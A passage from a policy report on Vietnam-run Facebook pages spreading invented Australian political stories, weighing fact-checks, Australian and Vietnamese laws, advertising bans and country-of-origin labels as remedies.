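AFP gives AU News Today as an example of the trade's persistence, but that page began posting political stories in mid-February, before the March removals, so it can't have replaced the removed pages. AU Swim Aquatics, created on 2 April, is a likelier replacement because it resembled a page that had disappeared, but nobody has shown that the same people ran both. In July, *Messi, Socceroos targeted with World Cup disinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) described Aussie Match Day, which posed as a local soccer fan page and attributed invented quotes to Lionel Messi. Its administrators were in Vietnam, Canada, Afghanistan, Bangladesh and the Central African Republic.

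Some pages have also kept publishing after being named in public. On 6 October, Elmas listed the pages that had copied two false stories from 365 Daily News. At least three of them, Pacific Ledger, Daily Observer and The Daily Brief, published new false stories in November. It is unclear whether anyone sent Meta that list, as AFP had done with its own. Either Meta saw the names and left the pages up, or it doesn't routinely check pages that a national news agency has exposed.

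Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Melbourne, told AFP that "a levelling-up of the skills in the disinformation world" had turned enforcement into a "cat-and-mouse game". Cohney expects the networks to become harder to bring down. That may be true of the best operators, but the pages on Elmas's list took little skill to catch, because they posted near-identical text and Facebook's own transparency data gave 365 Daily News's location as Vietnam. Meta seems not to be looking hard enough for these pages.

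Meta may be removing more pages than the public record shows, because fact-checkers see only the ones it has missed. It could be removing most new pages within days, before anyone in Australia notices them. Meta could show this by publishing how many Vietnam-run pages it removes and how old they are when removed.

### Fact-checking a post

Under Meta's fact-checking programme, an outside organisation rates a post, and Meta then attaches a warning and shows the post to fewer people, but doesn't delete it. AFP told the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's decisions about content, that anyone who tries to share a rated post sees an article explaining why it is misleading, and people who have already shared it get a notification. They can appeal, and AFP removes the strike against them once they correct the error. Posts by politicians are exempt, so a senator's Facebook post repeating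 an invented story would not be rated.

This approach suits readers who share something in good faith, because it tells them they were wrong without punishing them much. It also leaves the post available to people who want to judge it themselves. It has less effect on an operator who knew the story was false and has other pages.

It is unclear whether Meta's fact-checking programme still covers Australia. Meta ended it only in the United States in 2025, and AFP's April report mentions Asia and the European Union but not Australia. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA, 2025) wrote in September that efforts to support outside fact-checking appeared to be "stalling in Australia". Elmas's 18 November article about the Kevin Rudd story mentions no warning on any of the posts.

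Even a working programme could still be too slow. Daily Observer posted the Rudd story on 12 November, and Elmas published the correction six days later. The false story about Albanese insulting Peta Credlin had been up for ten days before AAP published its check, and the one about the $82 million Estimates scandal for nearly four weeks. AAP might have rated the posts before it published its checks. But the hoax video about Vanessa Bryant got its 36 million views in four days, so a rating that takes a week can come after most of a post's audience has seen it.

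The other difficulty is that the same story appears on several pages. The Credlin story appeared on 13 pages. The Rudd story was also on The Daily Brief and on Germany Trend, a page run from Germany and Pakistan. Software can find exact copies, but operators change the names and pictures. A fact-check rating on the original hoax about Barack Obama would not apply to a version about Rudd.

In June 2026, Lead Stories (2026) examined a quote that called compulsory LGBT armbands a political charade. Vietnam-run pages had attributed it to at least 13 athletes, including the baseball star Shohei Ohtani and the Australian football player Nick Larkey. The website behind one version had a headline about the baseball player Elly De La Cruz that contained look-alike letters from the Greek and Cyrillic alphabets. Most readers wouldn't notice them, but a program searching for the exact words would miss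 the headline.

Lead Stories handled these copies by checking the template instead of one post. It had done the same in September 2025, three days after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, when a single article covered false tributes attributed to ten singers and sports figures. Duke then described the whole pattern so that readers could recognise later stories about other people. This is a sensible response to a business that reuses its plots, but the people writing "More Labor corruption!" under the posts probably don't read fact-checking sites.

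Community Notes, Meta's replacement for fact-checks in the United States, has done worse on these pages. It lets users add corrections to posts. AFP examined hundreds of claims from the baseball network and found no visible notes, although some users had spotted the fakes and left warnings in the pages' reviews.

### The misinformation bill and the industry code

Australia came closest to a law on false content in 2024. The government's bill would have let the media regulator, ACMA, issue directions to platforms and penalise those that refused to act. According to the Queensland University of Technology, it covered only falsehoods "reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm". Serious harm included damage to the integrity of an election, harm to public health and vilification of a group.

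The Australian Government argued for the bill partly by citing influencers who promote dangerous health remedies "to make a quick buck", so a commercial motive would not have excused anyone. The bill's threshold would have excluded many of the Vietnam-run stories anyway, such as false condolences for a swimmer, though a false post about Muslims losing their citizenship after the Bondi attack might have met it. An invented Estimates hearing, two years before a federal election, would have been hard to classify.

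Critics had a serious free-speech argument against the bill. Fraser and Murphy, in *Bills Digest No. 14, 2024-25*, a briefing for members of parliament, found it unclear whether the bill was compatible with Australia's international obligations on freedom of expression. Someone would have had to decide which political claims were false and harmful, and a platform facing penalties would tend to remove claims it was unsure about. The government lacked the votes in the Senate and withdrew the bill in November 2024.

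That left a voluntary code, which the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described as the only instrument governing misinformation and disinformation in Australia. The Digital Industry Group (DIGI), which represents the platforms, published the code in February 2021. ACMA's *Online disinformation and misinformation* lists eight signatories, including Meta, Google and TikTok. They report each year on what they have done (ACMA, *Summary 4th report to government*, 2026), but ACMA can't fine a company for doing little.

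DIGI argues that the companies act without being forced to. Its *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (June 2025) cites new detection tools, partnerships and labels for AI content. Three months later, ACMA reported that the code's signatories were acting on fewer pieces of content. The drop could mean there was less false content to act on, though the pages about Australian politics multiplied over the following year.

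The code may also become narrower. UTS (2025) reported in October that DIGI was considering, as part of a review, whether to drop misinformation from the code and keep only disinformation. It is unclear whether DIGI has since done so. The narrower code would still cover an operator in Hanoi but not a reader who shared the story in good faith, and Facebook can seldom tell from a post which of the two wrote it.

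### Election rules

Australian election law requires political advertisements to name the person who authorised them, so that voters and officials know who is responsible. South Australia's electoral commission, ECSA, says the rule also applies to online and social media advertising in the state. The rule works on parties and lobby groups because they have an address and a reputation. It didn't stop the fake newspaper The Australian from copying the required wording and falsely claiming the Australian Christian Lobby's authorisation.

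South Australia has also banned AI-generated election advertisements unless they carry a clear label and the people shown have consented. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for a company, according to the Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA). The individual fine is about six months' salary in Hanoi, so it might deter someone running a page from there if South Australia could collect it.

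In March 2026, New South Wales became the second Australian jurisdiction with a law against political deepfakes. Victoria, which voted in November, had none at that point. One of the two new offences in New South Wales covers publishing digitally generated material that shows a real person doing something they did not do (Biometric Update, *NSW criminalizes political deepfakes ahead of 2027 elections*, 2026). The ban applies only during an election period, according to *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), a research paper for the state's parliament. The first general election under the law is due in 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

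Most of what the Vietnam-run pages publish would probably fall outside these laws, because the pages post all year, about federal politicians, and much of the deception is in the text. An invented quote beneath a real photograph may not count as a deepfake. Roth and Gotsis separate deepfakes from "cheapfakes", which people make with simple tools such as copy and paste. The composite pictures of Credlin with Albanese and Rudd could be cheapfakes.

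Widening the laws would bring back the free-speech problem. Members of the New South Wales parliament argued over whether the ban was consistent with the freedom of political communication implied in the Australian Constitution. Roth and Gotsis cite a study of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election, in which 78% relied on humour, flattery or exaggeration and did not try to deceive anyone. If Australian deepfakes are similar, a ban on every fake image of a politician would mostly catch images that were not meant to deceive.

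Another proposal would make it illegal to lie in political advertisements. The independent MP Zali Steggall renewed the push for a federal law in June 2026, and The Point (2026) cites a poll in which 92% of One Nation voters supported the idea. The Australia Institute, which campaigns for such laws, notes that lying in a political advertisement remains legal in Queensland and that a Victorian parliamentary committee recommended a ban in 2024. Such laws target people who campaign in Australia. A clickbait post about a politician may not legally count as an advertisement, and its author is overseas, beyond the reach of Australian authorities. The foreign interference offence is hard to use for the same reason, even if investigators found a government behind a page.

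### The digital duty of care

On 25 November 2026 the Australian parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs. The vote was 97 to 43 in the House and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), an Associated Press story on the website of the American ABC News. To win over the Greens, the government raised the maximum penalty from 109 million Australian dollars to 5% of a company's global revenue, which amounts to billions for a company as large as Meta.

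The law probably won't apply to invented political stories, although it puts the burden on Facebook, which can act, instead of on operators in Hanoi, whom Australian officials can't reach. Its core duty is to provide a "safe online environment", which the bill defined for adults as protection from a closed list of serious harms. National Secular Lobby's *Would the Digital Duty of Care Bill force religious teaching offline?* (2026) describes the list in the bill as introduced, which includes child sexual abuse, the promotion of suicide, explicit threats, serious harassment and gender-based violence. False political news was not on it. Neither the Associated Press nor Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that the Senate added it.

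Michael Davis, a law researcher writing for UTS (2026) about the September draft, saw little to suggest that the duty would cover risks to democracy or electoral integrity in practice. The European Union's Digital Services Act does cover such risks, but it didn't keep the hoax pages out of Belgium and the Netherlands.

In May, the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) came closer to addressing such pages. It suggested that platforms might have to redesign systems that allow automated or anonymous accounts to spread "seriously harmful inauthentic activity". It also proposed letting the communications minister add new kinds of harm by regulation. The government dropped that power in October, before introducing the bill, so adding false political news to the covered harms would now take another act of parliament.

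Smalley reports that the law will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. This could still reduce the pages' audience, because users who opt out should see fewer posts from pages they don't follow. But those users are likely to be the ones who already distrust what Facebook recommends.

No part of Australia's digital duty of care has taken effect. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), set the duty to begin 12 months after royal assent. If the final Act keeps that delay, Facebook will have no new duty until about the end of 2027. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election.

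Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". The Coalition objected to giving politicians power over lawful speech, and to the minister's role in particular, in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* (2026). The October change addressed part of that objection. Pauline Hanson, whose name the pages exploit more than almost anyone else's, also opposed the plan, and The New Daily's *The tide has turned against big tech's harm* (2026) quotes her warning against "Orwellian machinery".

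The more persuasive version of the objection, made in the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Digital Duty of Care*, is that platforms facing fines will remove legitimate speech out of caution. They risk a huge penalty for leaving up harmful material but usually none for deleting lawful material. The National Secular Lobby rejects most of the churches' complaints about the bill but accepts this one because some of the categories are vague.

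Josh Bornstein replies in The New Daily that laws against fraud, death threats and incitement to violence already limit speech without causing an outcry. That is a good answer for the harms on the list, most of which are already crimes, but it would not work for political falsehoods. Those are mostly legal, and a nervous company would have to distinguish them from exaggeration and satire in the middle of an argument. The critics' case is therefore much stronger against a wider law than against the narrow one that passed, which does little about the Vietnam-run pages.

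### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam can regulate the operators directly. Its National Assembly passed an artificial intelligence law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Le and Do, who work for a law firm there. The Star's *Vietnam AI law takes effect, first in South-East Asia* (2026) reports that companies must clearly label AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, that people can't readily tell from reality.

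As written, Vietnam's duty to label AI-generated content fits these pages well. Anyone who deploys AI must tell the public when it has created or edited text, sound, pictures or video that could cause confusion about real events or people, according to a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. An AI-written article about a Senate hearing that never happened could plainly cause such confusion. A later decree makes both those who generate such material and those who publish it responsible for the label, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam introduces mandatory labels for AI-generated content*.

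Vietcetera's *The First South East Asian Country To Pass An AI Law* notes that Vietnam's AI law doesn't yet specify penalties in detail. TechNode Global mentions fines or criminal proceedings, but for services that fail to tell users they are dealing with an AI. AI systems already in operation also get a grace period, which MARKETECH APAC puts at 12 months for most industries. If the grace period covers page operators' use of existing chatbots, the labelling duty may not bind them until March 2027.

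There is no public sign that Vietnam has used the law against a page operator. BeeUp's chief executive openly admitted in November that his employees publish fake news, which suggests he wasn't worried about the law. Officials may see little reason to act against stories that deceive Australians.

Labels would help less than they seem to, even if operators used them, because they would only identify an article as machine-written, and many true articles now carry the same notice. An operator who typed out an old hoax by hand would not need a label. The law would do more good if Vietnam used it as a reason to inspect the companies, since inspectors could see their accounts, clients and websites.

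### Advertising money and country labels

The pages AAP and AFP examined earn most of their known income from websites, so advertising companies could cut off that income without Facebook's help. In the Netherlands, Justice for Prosperity traced 203 pages to 15 networks that shared websites. If advertising companies refused to place advertisements for the 15 owners, all 203 pages would lose their website income. Facebook would have to decide on each page separately, and the owners could start again the next day. Australia's three fake newspapers shared one website, so a single refusal would have been enough to cut off that income.

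Advertising companies already have rules about which sites they will serve, and they have to know whom they are paying, so they would not need to judge whether Hanson had said something in parliament. Some publishers barely hide their location, and the terms of service of jervisfamily.com, the site behind the armband quote, disclosed that its publisher was in Vietnam. Many websites also post a public file, ads.txt, which lists the companies allowed to sell their advertising space. Reporters could use it to identify those companies and ask them about a particular site.

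Owners can replace a website cheaply, but they still need somebody to receive the money, and a bank account in a real name is harder to replace. An owner could use a relative's name or move to a less careful advertising company, which would probably pay less. Automated removals could also hurt honest publishers, because small news sites depend on the same few advertising companies. A real local paper could be cut off by mistake and have nobody at Google to call.

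Cutting off Meta's own payments would mostly affect other people, such as the Indonesian creators.

A second proposal is to show the countries where a page's administrators are based beside every post, since few people who see a story in their feed will open the page's transparency record to find them. A "Managed from Vietnam" label under the name The Australian would have shown readers what Reinwald could report only after an investigation. Such a label leaves the post up and lets readers draw their own conclusions, so it largely avoids the free-speech objection.

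Labelling pages with their administrators' country would work unevenly. Facebook gave no country for most of the pages in the Cambodian investigation, so Meta would first have to find the missing locations. Daily Observer has administrators in the United States as well as Vietnam, so a label showing only one country could mislead. Operators could hide their location or pay someone in Sydney to be the visible administrator. The label would disappear when a reader copied the text into a local group. Exiles and dissidents might have good reasons not to reveal where they live, so Meta would need an exception that content farms couldn't exploit.

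Nobody has published a test of such a label on these pages. Meta could run one cheaply by showing the label to a random half of users and comparing how often each half clicked.

### What each remedy does to the income

The table roughly compares the remedies using the earlier example, in which a post with 100,000 views earns $30 at an RPM of US$10. The effects assumed in the table are invented.

| Remedy | Step of the business it hits | Income from the post | Likely response |
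|---|---|---|---|
| A fact-check that stops the post after 90% of its views | Views of one post | $27 | Publish the story again with new names |
| Removal of the page after the post has run its course | Followers, and so later posts | $30, then nothing from that page | Start or buy another page |
| A country label that halves the clicks | Clicks | $15 | Hide the location, or hire an administrator in Australia |
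| Loss of a good advertising company, cutting the RPM to $2 | Advertising income | $6 | Apply again under another name |

The table omits the laws because they work indirectly, through other parties. The digital duty of care could make Meta remove such pages faster if parliament ever extended it to cover them, and Vietnam's law could be used to close an office that runs them. State deepfake rules might make an operator replace a picture.

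The effect of removals and fact-checks depends heavily on timing. A fact-check that arrived after a tenth of the views would cut the income to $3, less than would remain if the operator lost a good advertising company. Meta could come closer to that speed by checking new posts against hoaxes that fact-checkers have already rated, including the American originals. Removals would also hurt operators much more if Meta simultaneously took down all the pages that link to the same website, because operators would have no other page from which to send readers there.

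Some operators could still make a living under an advertising ban. At $6 per 100,000 views, earning one Hanoi salary would take about 8.3 million views a month. Most single pages could not reach that, but someone running 68 pages with two posts a day on each would need only about 2,000 views per post. To make the largest operators give up, a ban would have to cover the owners at each new company they moved to.
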